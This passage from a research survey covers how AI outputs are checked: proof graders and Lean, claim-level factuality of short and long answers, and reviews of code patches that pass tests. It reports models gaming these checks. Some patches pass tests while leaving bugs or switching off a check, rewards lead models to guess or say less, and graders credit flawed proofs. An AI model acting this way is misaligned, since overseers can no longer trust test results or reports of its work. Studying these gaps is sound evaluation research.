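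Dekoninck and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,733 graded proofs, almost all from high-school competitions. Its accuracy at grading new proofs of the same kind rose from 70.7% to 83.8%, but its accuracy on proofs from the Putnam rose only from 72.1% to 75.0%. The Putnam problems require undergraduate mathematics but were not harder for models to prove. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved about 83% of them, while the best model solved only 18% of the problems from the IMO Shortlist, the pool from which IMO problems are chosen. The smaller gain on the Putnam therefore probably reflects unfamiliar subject matter more than difficulty.

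Partial credit is harder to assign than a pass or fail. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) compares evaluators' scores with experts' scores on 435 proofs. The best design, ProofGrader, gave o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme, ran it five times and took the median score. Its scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.926 points on a scale from 0 to 7.

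Some of ProofGrader's errors were serious. It gave too much credit to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even when a central claim was false, and it treated some fatal errors as minor gaps. In other cases it was too strict, counting the same flaw twice or requiring justification for trivial steps.

With the marking scheme and reference solution, a single run of o3 was off by 0.964 points on average. Without them, it was off by 1.680 and overrated the weakest proofs, those that deserved 0 to 2 points, by an average of 1.7. Nobody can supply a reference solution for an open problem, so grading without these aids is the more realistic case.

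ProofGrader was still useful for choosing among proofs. o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts scored them all. The proofs ProofGrader chose averaged 4.14 points, and always choosing the best proof would have averaged 4.62. Proofs chosen by an evaluator that only answered "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48. Such an evaluator can't rank the proofs it marks incorrect by how close they are to being right.

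A grader's scores can correlate highly with experts' scores even when it misgrades individual proofs. Luong and colleagues built a grader whose average score for each model correlated with the experts' at 0.93 on the advanced problems, because errors on single proofs largely cancelled out. In a harder test, models graded 1,000 individual proofs as correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect, without reference solutions. The best model graded only 54.0% of them correctly.

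### What smaller verifiers miss

If judging proofs takes less skill than writing them, developers could use cheap models to check expensive ones. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models at grading olympiad proofs. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, so guessing gives 50%. The averages ranged from 76.6% for the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

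The smaller models did worse mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs. They were also less consistent when asked about the same proof three times. Some repeated the proof's faulty step and called it valid, while others silently supplied a missing argument and gave the proof credit for it.

Naik and colleagues had an AI agent search for prompts that address these failures. One prompt tells the model to repair the proof and reject it if the repair is substantial. In the final method, the model judges each proof 12 times, using eight different prompts, and accepts it if at least eight of the 12 verdicts are favourable. On one set of olympiad proofs, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%. The model's weights did not change, so the improvement came from elicitation, and the smaller model already had much of the necessary skill.

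Stronger models had more trouble grading university proofs. Kong and colleagues had experts mark 888 of them. GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. When a rejection counted only if the model also identified the real problem, GPT-5.5's rejection rate for invalid proofs fell to 55.1%.

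A verdict on a proof can be right for the wrong reason, just like a numerical answer. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) observes that a verifier trained only on whether its verdict is right earns a reward about half the time by guessing, and training may then reinforce the poor reasoning that came before the guess. Kong and colleagues compared two rewards for a 35-billion-parameter verifier in a test on 94 examples. The verifier rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs when trained with a reward for the verdict alone, and 72.1% when the reward also covered agreement with the experts' explanation.

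### Requiring every verdict to be favourable

Kong and colleagues' final verifier checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every check. Like the repeated analyses in DeepSeekMath-V2, this rule catches more faults, but it also gives a valid proof eight chances to be wrongly rejected.

In their test, requiring all eight checks to accept a proof, instead of relying on one, raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the checks were independent, nearly every invalid proof would fail, but only about 19% of valid ones would pass. Repeated checks by the same model therefore mostly give the same verdict, so eight favourable verdicts are much weaker evidence than eight independent ones would be.

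The final verifier did better than GPT-5.5, which accepted 63.2% of the valid proofs in this test and rejected 80.0% of the invalid ones. However, Kong and colleagues trained their verifier on about 2,000 expert-marked proofs at the same university level. The result shows the value of hard labels but doesn't test whether easy labels would have been enough.

Requiring unanimity has a greater downside when the judges are different models. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested three inexpensive judges on Ma and colleagues' 435 proofs. Experts had passed 94 of these proofs. The reported rates correspond to the following counts.

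| Rule | Proofs accepted | Valid proofs among them | Flawed proofs among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three judges accept | 98 | 77 | 21 |
| All three judges accept | 62 | 55 | 7 |

Someone who wants to publish a proof may prefer the stricter rule, but in training it would withhold the reward from 39 of the 94 valid proofs.

### What a proof checker can settle

In Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof as code. A small core program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results according to fixed rules, and it rejects the whole proof if any step doesn't. It needs no reference solution and accepts any valid argument. Even a long, original proof can therefore be checked automatically, and developers can use the result as a training reward, as they would with a numerical answer.

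In 2025, this reliability meant solving far fewer problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro proved almost 83% of a set of Putnam problems in ordinary language, while the best open model for writing Lean proofs solved less than 19%. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that by May 2026 a Google DeepMind system called AlphaProof Nexus had settled nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and written its proofs in Lean.

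Lean checks the proof of the formal statement it receives, but not whether that statement matches the original problem. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that some natural number n satisfies n² = n − 1, because n = 0 works under this definition. No such number exists in ordinary arithmetic. Someone with expertise has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original problem, which is usually much less work than checking a long proof.

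*Magenta* (2026) describes a system in which a judge model does part of this work. After Lean accepts a proof, the judge compares the formal version with the original problem and the informal solution. It marks the solution incomplete if the formal version differs in substance or leaves out part of the argument. The system's developers still asked a former IMO medallist to grade the 2026 solutions. People also have to decide whether a theorem is interesting and whether its proof explains anything, which Lean does not assess.

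### Hard proofs whose training is unknown

Models can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and a version in Lean, as Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture concerns how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the best solutions to many optimisation problems.

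Other results are hard to find but easy to check, even without Lean. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when systems of polynomials can be reversed. Confirming the counterexample took only a calculation. Mathematicians had verified it by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026).

These results show that difficulty alone doesn't prevent models from doing open-ended mathematics. But we can't tell from a correct proof how the model was trained, so the results don't show that easy labels were enough. The model could have learned from numerical answers, proofs that Lean had accepted, expert grades or an evaluator such as DeepSeek's, and these may have covered hard problems as well as easy ones.

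A large search can also make up for a low success rate. If a model proves a theorem in one of every 1,000 attempts, it has a 95% chance of at least one success in 3,000 independent attempts, and Lean can pick out the valid proof. The evaluator doesn't have to generalize in this case, because Lean's rules are the same for easy and hard theorems, but essays and research plans have no equivalent checker.

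The published successes are also a selection. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on their main result for at least a decade, and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown confirming that there had been failures on other major problems. A fair comparison of models trained on easy and hard problems would have to give both the same number of attempts and count failures as well as successes.

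## The same facts asked alone and in long answers

A long factual answer, unlike a proof, can be partly right, so graders can split it into claims and check each one. These checks show that models get some facts right when asked about them alone but wrong in a longer answer, and that the share of false claims grows with length. Training can lower that share in both formats, mostly by making models leave out facts they don't know or decline to answer.

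### Scoring an answer claim by claim

FActScore, a method from 2023, has a language model break an answer into short claims that each contain one piece of information. "Harrison Ford is an American actor, born on July 13, 1942" becomes three claims, about his nationality, his profession and his birth date. A model then checks each claim against a Wikipedia page. Factual precision is the fraction of claims that the page supports.

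The result depends heavily on the evidence used to check the claims, because a true claim counts as false if the reference page doesn't mention it. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three people with full internet access checked 786 claims from biographies. FActScore's verdicts matched the majority verdict on 70% of claims. The paper's own method, which searches the web for every claim that Wikipedia doesn't support, matched it on 89%.

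Precision alone favors answers that make few claims. An answer with 20 claims, 16 of them supported, has a precision of 80%, while an answer consisting of one supported claim has 100%. To correct for this, researchers choose a target number of claims, K, and define recall as the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With K = 20, the longer answer scores 80% and the single-claim answer about 10%.

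This correction has two weaknesses. K is often the median number of claims in the answers under comparison, so adding another model can change every model's score. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found that this changed F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. Claims that are true but irrelevant also earn full credit. When a model filtered them out, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on other factual requests. These drops are upper limits, because the filter also removed many relevant claims.

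Scores for short questions usually have the opposite bias. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that ranking models by accuracy favours one that guesses over one that admits uncertainty. A model can therefore raise its score on short questions by guessing more, and its precision on long answers by saying less, without learning anything.

### Five facts, asked singly and together

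*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, October 2025) introduced a test called SLAQ. The researchers chose 600 Wikipedia topics, half from heavily read pages and half from rarely read ones. For each topic, a model wrote five short questions and one long question that asked for the same five facts. They checked all the questions by hand and gave them to 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the answers against a key, and its marks matched a human marker's on 92% of short answers and 95% of long ones.

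Most models got 30% to 50% of the facts right, and all but the two smallest did better on the short questions. Both formats covered the same facts, so the gap can't be due to one format having harder facts.

For nearly every model, correctness matched across the two formats on 73% to 78% of the facts. A match means that both answers were right or both were wrong, and two wrong answers can differ. If a model got 45% of facts right when asked alone and 40% right in long answers, the results would match on 51% of facts even if they were unrelated. If they matched on 75%, the model would be right in both formats on 30% of facts, wrong in both on 45%, right only in the long answer on 10%, and right only when asked alone on 15%, which is a third of the facts it got right alone.

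Models with similar match rates can also differ greatly in how many facts they get right. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues subtracted the share of facts that were wrong in both formats from the share that were right in both, and got results from −0.01 to −0.51. With a match rate of 75%, −0.01 means that about 37% of facts were right in both formats, and −0.51 means that only 12% were. A weak model can therefore reach the steady match rate largely by getting the same facts wrong in both formats, although the paper calls that rate an intrinsic property of modern models.

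Within the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first requested fact to 30.1% on the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that having to supply several facts makes each later one harder to retrieve. The later facts may also be less well known, because a model that writes five questions from an article may start with the best-known facts. Comparing short-question accuracy on the first and fifth facts would separate these explanations, since lower accuracy on the fifth would mean that part of the decline comes from the difficulty of the facts themselves.

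### Do errors breed errors?

Models were also more likely to get a fact right after a run of correct facts, and less likely after a run of errors. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues call this momentum and conclude that earlier errors in an answer cause later ones. However, a model that knows some topics better than others would show the same pattern even if the facts in an answer didn't influence each other.

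Suppose a model gets 60% of facts right on half of the topics and 20% on the other half, and that facts within a topic are independent. Overall accuracy is 40%. The chance that two facts from the same topic are both right is the average of 0.6² and 0.2², which is 20%. After one correct fact, the chance that the next is right is therefore 0.20/0.40, or 50%. After one wrong fact, it is 0.20/0.60, or 33%. The chances differ because a correct fact makes it more likely that the topic is one the model knows better, even though getting that fact right doesn't help the model with the next one.

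The table compares this calculation with the SLAQ results. For the runs of three and four, the calculation starts at the beginning of the answer.

| Preceding facts | Chance the next is right, with no influence | SLAQ |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong | 33% | 30% |
| One right | 50% | 45% |
| Four right in a row | 60% | 57% |
| Three wrong in a row | 24% | 24% |

Two kinds of topic are enough to reproduce nearly the whole effect, and SLAQ deliberately mixes famous and obscure topics. The runs of right and wrong answers are therefore not evidence that facts in a long answer influence one another, though they still may. The short questions could serve as a control, because a model answers each one separately. If runs are just as common in the short answers, influence within the long answer can't be the cause.

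Zhao and colleagues had tested for error propagation more directly in May 2025, using biographies written by GPT-4o. They marked each claim in an answer as 0 if it was supported and 1 if it wasn't, then calculated how strongly each mark correlated with later ones. They subtracted each answer's average error rate, which removes most of the difference between familiar and obscure people. Neighbouring claims had a correlation of about 0.1, and claims further apart had almost none. Even the small correlation may not mean one error caused another, because neighbouring claims often come from the same sentence.

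They also changed the facts in the first sentence, for instance by giving Harrison Ford the wrong birth date, and had GPT-4o continue from there. This lowered the precision of the first sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%. Precision fell only from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second sentence, and it rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%, across everything after the first sentence. At least in this test, an early error had little effect on the precision of later claims. But a wrong birth date affects little else in a biography, and a wrong profession might do more damage.

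These results show that the step-error calculation for puzzles only partly applies to factual answers. Longer answers are still less likely to be free of errors, but most claims don't depend on the ones before them.

### Why longer answers contain a larger share of false claims

If one error doesn't lead to others, something else must make long answers less accurate. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, changing only the requested length. When the length rose from 100 to 500 words, precision fell from 94.5% to 90.5% on biographies and from 98.1% to 96.9% on the other subjects.

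They then tested whether the amount of preceding text was responsible. They had GPT-4o write about a person's early life and then 200 words about their career. Lengthening the first part from 100 to about 400 words barely changed precision on the career part (92.5% to 92.3%).

Their main explanation is that the model runs out of facts it has learned well. To test this, they compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts, balancing the topics across prompts. Splitting the answer raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 points, including a rise from 82.5% to 85.4% for early life and personal life. This fits the explanation, but the experiment doesn't measure which facts GPT-4o has learned well.

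The length study and SLAQ therefore measure different things. When GPT-4o chooses what to include, its longer answers contain harder facts, so precision declines mainly because of difficulty. SLAQ fixes the facts in advance, so its gap between short and long answers comes from the format. Both effects can occur together, and a developer who looks only at the precision of long answers can't tell how much each contributes.

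### Training on one format and testing on the other

SLAQ and the length study tested finished models, so neither shows what happens when the supervision changes. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues compared five training methods on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. KnowRL and FAITH reward short answers that match a key, while FLAME, FactAlign and FactGRPO score the claims in long answers. The table gives results on 1,000 short questions from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and on 490 biographies. In most of the remaining SimpleQA answers, the model declined to guess. Precision is averaged over answers, and an answer without claims counts as zero.

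| Method | Format of training | Short questions, right | Short questions, wrong | Supported claims per biography | Biography precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.4% | 15.4% | 12.0 | 35.1% |
| KnowRL | Short | 3.2% | 14.6% | 11.3 | 28.1% |
| FAITH | Short | 4.9% | 95.1% | 0.4 | 37.4% |
| FLAME | Long | 3.2% | 11.7% | 10.6 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | Long | 3.2% | 15.5% | 11.7 | 34.3% |
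| FactGRPO | Long | 5.2% | 53.4% | 10.1 | 34.2% |

Neither method trained on short answers improved long answers. KnowRL's biographies contained more claims than the original model's but fewer supported claims. FAITH had the highest precision only because its biographies had shrunk to about a sentence. On a second set of requests for long answers, most of FAITH's answers contained no claims, and excluding those answers from the average would raise its precision from 10% to 78%.

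FactGRPO, which trained on long answers, more than tripled the share of wrong short answers. Its reward comes from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025). The main term is S/(T + 1), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, and further terms cover detail and relevance. A refusal contains no claims and scores zero on the main term, while a guess with any chance of being right scores above zero on average, which may be why the model stopped declining to answer. The main term also gives longer answers a higher score at the same precision, because 9 supported claims out of 10 score 0.82 and 18 out of 20 score 0.86. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the FactGRPO biographies.

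The methods also differ in data, reward and training algorithm, so these failures don't isolate the effect of format. Amatya and colleagues trained with each method only once, and for less time than the original researchers did. But no method clearly beat the untrained model even in the format it was trained on. Apart from FAITH's, the only statistically significant gain was FactGRPO's 0.017 in F1@K on biographies, after the relevance filter.

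Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) had more success with a simpler reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They trained Qwen3-8B on real chat requests and gave each answer a reward of 1 if a verifier found no contradiction with retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. The share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, and the average share of wrong answers on two sets of short questions fell from 60.6% to 27.6%.

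The improvement on short questions came mostly from declining to answer. On PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects, the trained model declined 55% of the time. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, almost the same as the 20.2% before training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly concludes that training its own model for calibrated answers reduced the number of wrong answers without increasing the number of right ones.

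Long answers lost little correct detail under this reward. The average biography went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number that were correct barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark scored by a judge model, fell only slightly, from 54.7% before training to 53.9%. When Chen and colleagues rewarded the percentage of supported claims instead, the win rate fell to 42.2%. That model wrote vaguer answers and added true but irrelevant statements.

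*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that caution learned from short questions generalized to long answers. After training, Qwen3-4B declined about 30% of requests for biographies. But the training also included long answers, which earned the main reward only if every claim was supported, so the model could have learned caution from those.

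This reward strongly favors short answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims is fully correct 36% of the time, and one with 5 claims is fully correct 77% of the time. Cutting 15 claims therefore raises the expected reward by 0.41, while the penalty for too little detail was at most 0.2. On LongFact, a set of requests for detailed factual answers, claim accuracy rose from 89.9% to 97.3%, but the average number of correct claims per answer (number of claims times accuracy) fell from about 20 to 14. On biographies, the number of correct claims rose from about 5 to 6 because so many of the original claims had been false.

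The caution also depended on the wording of the prompt. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues gave half of the training prompts an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they left this instruction out of every test prompt, the model failed to recognise any of the unanswerable questions.

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) isolates the effect of format better by holding the facts fixed. Models first trained on various request forms, then read new facts about capital cities written only as statements. The earlier practice made them much better at producing the new facts on request. It helped even when the practice answers were wrong or were about currencies instead of capitals. Practice with other facts helped almost as much as practice with the target facts. A model can therefore learn how to answer a kind of request separately from learning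 the facts. But all the answers were short, so we can't assume the same would work for biographies.

These experiments show how changing the format or reward affects factuality. None of them compares training on easy facts with training on hard ones while keeping the format the same, so we can't use them to calculate the supervision gap recovered (SGR) for easy facts.

### Detecting false claims in the other format

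A detector of false claims is a kind of evaluator, and training one on short answers would take much less checking, because each contains a single fact. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B. The probes scored each name, date or citation for how likely it was to be invented. Some were trained only on short trivia answers and others only on long answers, in which Claude Sonnet 4 had labelled each item using web searches.

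The researchers compared the probes by AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. On short answers, the probes trained on long answers were less than 0.05 behind those trained on short ones. On long answers, the probes trained on short ones were about 0.10 behind, and adding more short training examples did not close the gap. Both kinds of probe were tested on the same items, so the difficulty of the test can't explain the difference. However, the training sets differed in subject matter as well as length.

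How serious a gap of 0.10 is depends on the baseline. In the main experiment, a linear probe with mixed training data reached 0.85 on long answers. If the probes trained on long answers did about as well, those trained on short answers reached about 0.75, or roughly 70% of the same improvement over guessing. But a simple measure based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words scored 0.76 without any labels, so training on labeled short answers would have added nothing over that baseline.

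Even the best detectors miss many errors in long answers. A version that also adjusted the weights of Llama 3.3 70B caught 72% of the false items in long answers while wrongly flagging 10% of the true ones. On trivia, it caught 95% with the same false alarm rate. The labels for long answers were also less reliable. The labelling method found 81% of the errors that the researchers planted in Wikipedia passages and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

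### Larger and newer models

SLAQ tested no model with more than 12 billion parameters, and stronger models know many more facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts in its test. They still failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when answering directly, and 11% to 12% when they could reason first. Most of their errors therefore came from failing to retrieve facts they had stored. Better elicitation could reduce these errors, but a correct short answer doesn't guarantee that the model will retrieve the same fact in a long one.

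Developers' own figures show that long answers have improved. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* covers real ChatGPT requests answered by models that could search the web.

| Model | False claims | Answers with a major false claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
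| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The reasoning version of GPT-5 made far fewer false claims than its predecessor, o3, and, on average, only 0.5 fewer correct claims per answer. Web search probably accounts for part of this accuracy, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the models recall facts on their own.

According to the newsletter writer karozieminski's account of OpenAI's system card, individual claims by GPT-5.5 in 2026 were right about 23% more often than those by GPT-5.4, but its answers were only 3% less likely to contain a mistake because they included more facts. As a hypothetical example, if the share of false claims falls from 2% to 1.5% while answers grow from 10 claims to 13, about 18% of answers contain an error both before and after.

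Scores on short questions also still depend on how willing a model is to guess. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 without access to sources. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. None of these frontier figures compares short and long answers about the same fact, so they can't show whether the gap SLAQ found in small models has closed.

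## Reviews of code that passes its tests

Code is easier to check than most open-ended work because a computer can run it. Developers write tests that compare what a program does with what it should do, and use the results to score models and reward them in training. But tests cover only some of a program's behaviour, and when reviewers and researchers look more closely at code that has passed, they find faults in a substantial share of it. In the clearest comparison of easy and hard training on whole projects, training on easy tasks also transferred much less well than training on easy exam questions did in Hase and colleagues' work.

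### What tests check and miss

A test gives a program an input and checks the output. Suppose a model has to write a function that recognises leap years, and it writes this:

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The function returns "true" for any year divisible by 4. It passes tests for 2023 (false), 2024 (true) and 2000 (true). It fails a fourth test, for 1900, because a year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

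A function that returns "true" only for 2000 and 2024 would pass all four tests, since it returns "false" for 1900. Anyone who read the code would reject it, but under a reward based on these tests it would score the same as a correct solution.

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes self-contained problems like this one, where the prompt includes everything the model needs, from tasks that require changing an existing project. In a large project, a change can produce the right output and still be unacceptable because it breaks a feature elsewhere, lacks documentation, or is so hard to read that nobody can safely modify it later.

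SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for such changes, uses real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The model submits a patch, a set of code changes, and tests check that the patch solves the problem and that some existing features still work. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks that people screened for quality.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares test results with a fuller review. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The model's patches passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR staff then reviewed 15 patches and judged that none was ready to use.

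Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests, so the review is weak evidence of how often passing code is acceptable. None of the four was acceptable, but that is compatible with a true rate as high as 60%. The faults are more informative than the rate. One of the four patches had an error in its main function, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that repairs would take an average of 26 minutes per patch, a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole task.

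In a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, who decide which changes go into those projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, and most of these patches had passed the SWE-bench tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. Nobody told the maintainers which patches came from models. They approved only 68% of the human-written patches.

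To allow for the maintainers' strictness, METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, scores based on review were on average 24.2 points lower than scores based on tests, compared with 34.9 points lower without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests.

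The maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, some for breaking other code, and some for not solving the reported problem. The last reason is the most serious, because the tests should have caught those patches. The mix of faults differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

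The models were at a disadvantage because they had one attempt and couldn't revise their patches after feedback, whereas a human contributor would. But METR also helped them by telling the maintainers not to penalise patches for lacking tests. All five models date from 2024 and 2025, and METR found only weak evidence on whether the gap was growing or shrinking.

A newer experiment shows a similar gap in a current model. Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *BuggyMLE*, planted bugs in working machine-learning projects and asked models to repair them. In projects with ten bugs, Claude Opus 5.5 restored performance to 92.2% of its original level on average. But it fully repaired only 3 of 22 projects under a stricter standard, which included a judge model's check that each bug was gone. They report that Opus often reached the target performance while leaving some bugs in place.

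### Re-scoring old solutions with more tests

Adding tests is cheaper than hiring maintainers, and researchers can run the new tests on solutions that models have already submitted. SWE-bench runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the original problem. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) first ran all of each project's existing tests on patches from three AI tools that had passed SWE-bench. Of these patches, 7.8% failed, which lowered the tools' scores by 4.5 points on average.

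They then had a language model write tests to expose differences between a passing patch and the human one. In these tests, 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently from the human patch. Different behaviour isn't always wrong, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 certainly incorrect. They estimate that the weaknesses together inflated the tools' scores by about six points.

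One of the incorrect patches was for a geometry program that, in one mode, rejected ordinary points because it wrongly detected imaginary coordinates. The patch turned off the check in that mode. The program then accepted ordinary points, as the tests required, but it also accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched for such faults more aggressively. They had a language model write tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests didn't reach. The model also wrote deliberately faulty patches and added tests to catch any that passed. Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the existing tests, from the 30 highest-ranked systems on SWE-bench Verified, and 2,184 (19.8%) failed. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

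*UTBoost* (2025), an earlier project, found far fewer faults. It identified 169 wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified, enough to change 24.4% of the rankings. The number of faults found therefore depends heavily on how researchers look for them.

More tests can also reject valid work. OpenAI notes that tests from real projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one solution. Yu and colleagues used a language model to loosen tests that rejected correct alternatives, but some judgments remain debatable. In one task, 25 patches failed a new test because they didn't convert a database password to text. The original tests had used only text passwords, and Yu and colleagues' summary of the request doesn't mention any other kind.

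Yu and colleagues also found that tests for harder tasks were not more thorough. They strengthened the tests for a similar share of tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. A developer who moves from easy to hard tasks therefore can't assume that the tests will catch mistakes better.

### Training on projects with few or many bugs

Wu and colleagues also ran one of the few programming experiments that resemble the crossed design. They trained copies of the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B to repair machine-learning projects. The easy training tasks had one to five altered blocks of code, and the hard ones had about 30 or more. Each copy learned first from successful repairs by stronger models and then through reinforcement learning.

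The table shows how many of 22 test projects each copy fully repaired. The last two columns give the average performance of the repaired projects as a percentage of the original level.

| Training | 1 bug, repaired | 5 bugs, repaired | 10 bugs, repaired | 5 bugs, performance | 10 bugs, performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 0 | 49.3 | 48.8 |
| Easy tasks | 11 | 0 | 0 | 54.6 | 48.0 |
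| Hard tasks | 5 | 4 | 2 | 67.3 | 59.6 |
| All difficulties | 16 | 5 | 4 | 77.4 | 81.1 |

Easy training helped greatly with single bugs but produced no full repairs of projects with five or ten bugs, while hard training produced four. With so few projects, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.125), so the performance figures are more useful. On projects with five bugs, easy training gained 5.3 points and hard training gained 18.0, a supervision gap recovered (SGR) of 29%. On projects with ten bugs, SGR was slightly below zero. Both SGRs are far below those usually found for exam questions.

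The easy copy learned from 936 example repairs and the hard copy from 628, so the number of examples doesn't obviously explain the difference. But each hard example contained many more bugs, so the hard copy may have had more practice at finding them. Fixing several bugs also requires the model to keep searching after fixing the first one, which it doesn't practice on a project with one bug.

Training only on hard examples produced fewer full repairs of single bugs than training only on easy ones. The copy trained on all difficulties did better than both on every full-repair count, but it also had far more training data, so its advantage may not come only from the mixture of difficulties.

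### Easy, medium and hard programming problems

Self-contained problems give a different result. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model by reinforcement learning on 3,036 easy, medium or hard problems. They based difficulty on how often another model solved each problem, and tested the trained models on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition-style programming problems.

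Training on easy problems gave quick early gains, but training on medium problems gave better results on medium and hard tests. Models trained only on hard problems learned slowly and did worse on LiveCodeBench, so a model trained on hard problems is not always a suitable upper limit for calculating SGR. Sun and colleagues had already found this in mathematics.

The likely reason is the same as in mathematics, where a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, all eight attempts in a group will fail about 66% of the time. Wu and colleagues avoided much of this problem by starting with example repairs and giving partial credit for each bug fixed.

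Training on challenging problems also helped in other studies when the model could learn from them. *Scaling Data Difficulty* (2026) reports that a newer, harder training set improved scores on hard LiveCodeBench and AtCoder problems by 20.7% to 22.0% relative to an easier set, though the sets differed in more than difficulty. In *DRIVE* (2025), ordinary reinforcement learning made little progress on problems the model usually failed. Adding 109 hard problems in a second stage, with more attempts at each, improved performance and generalization.

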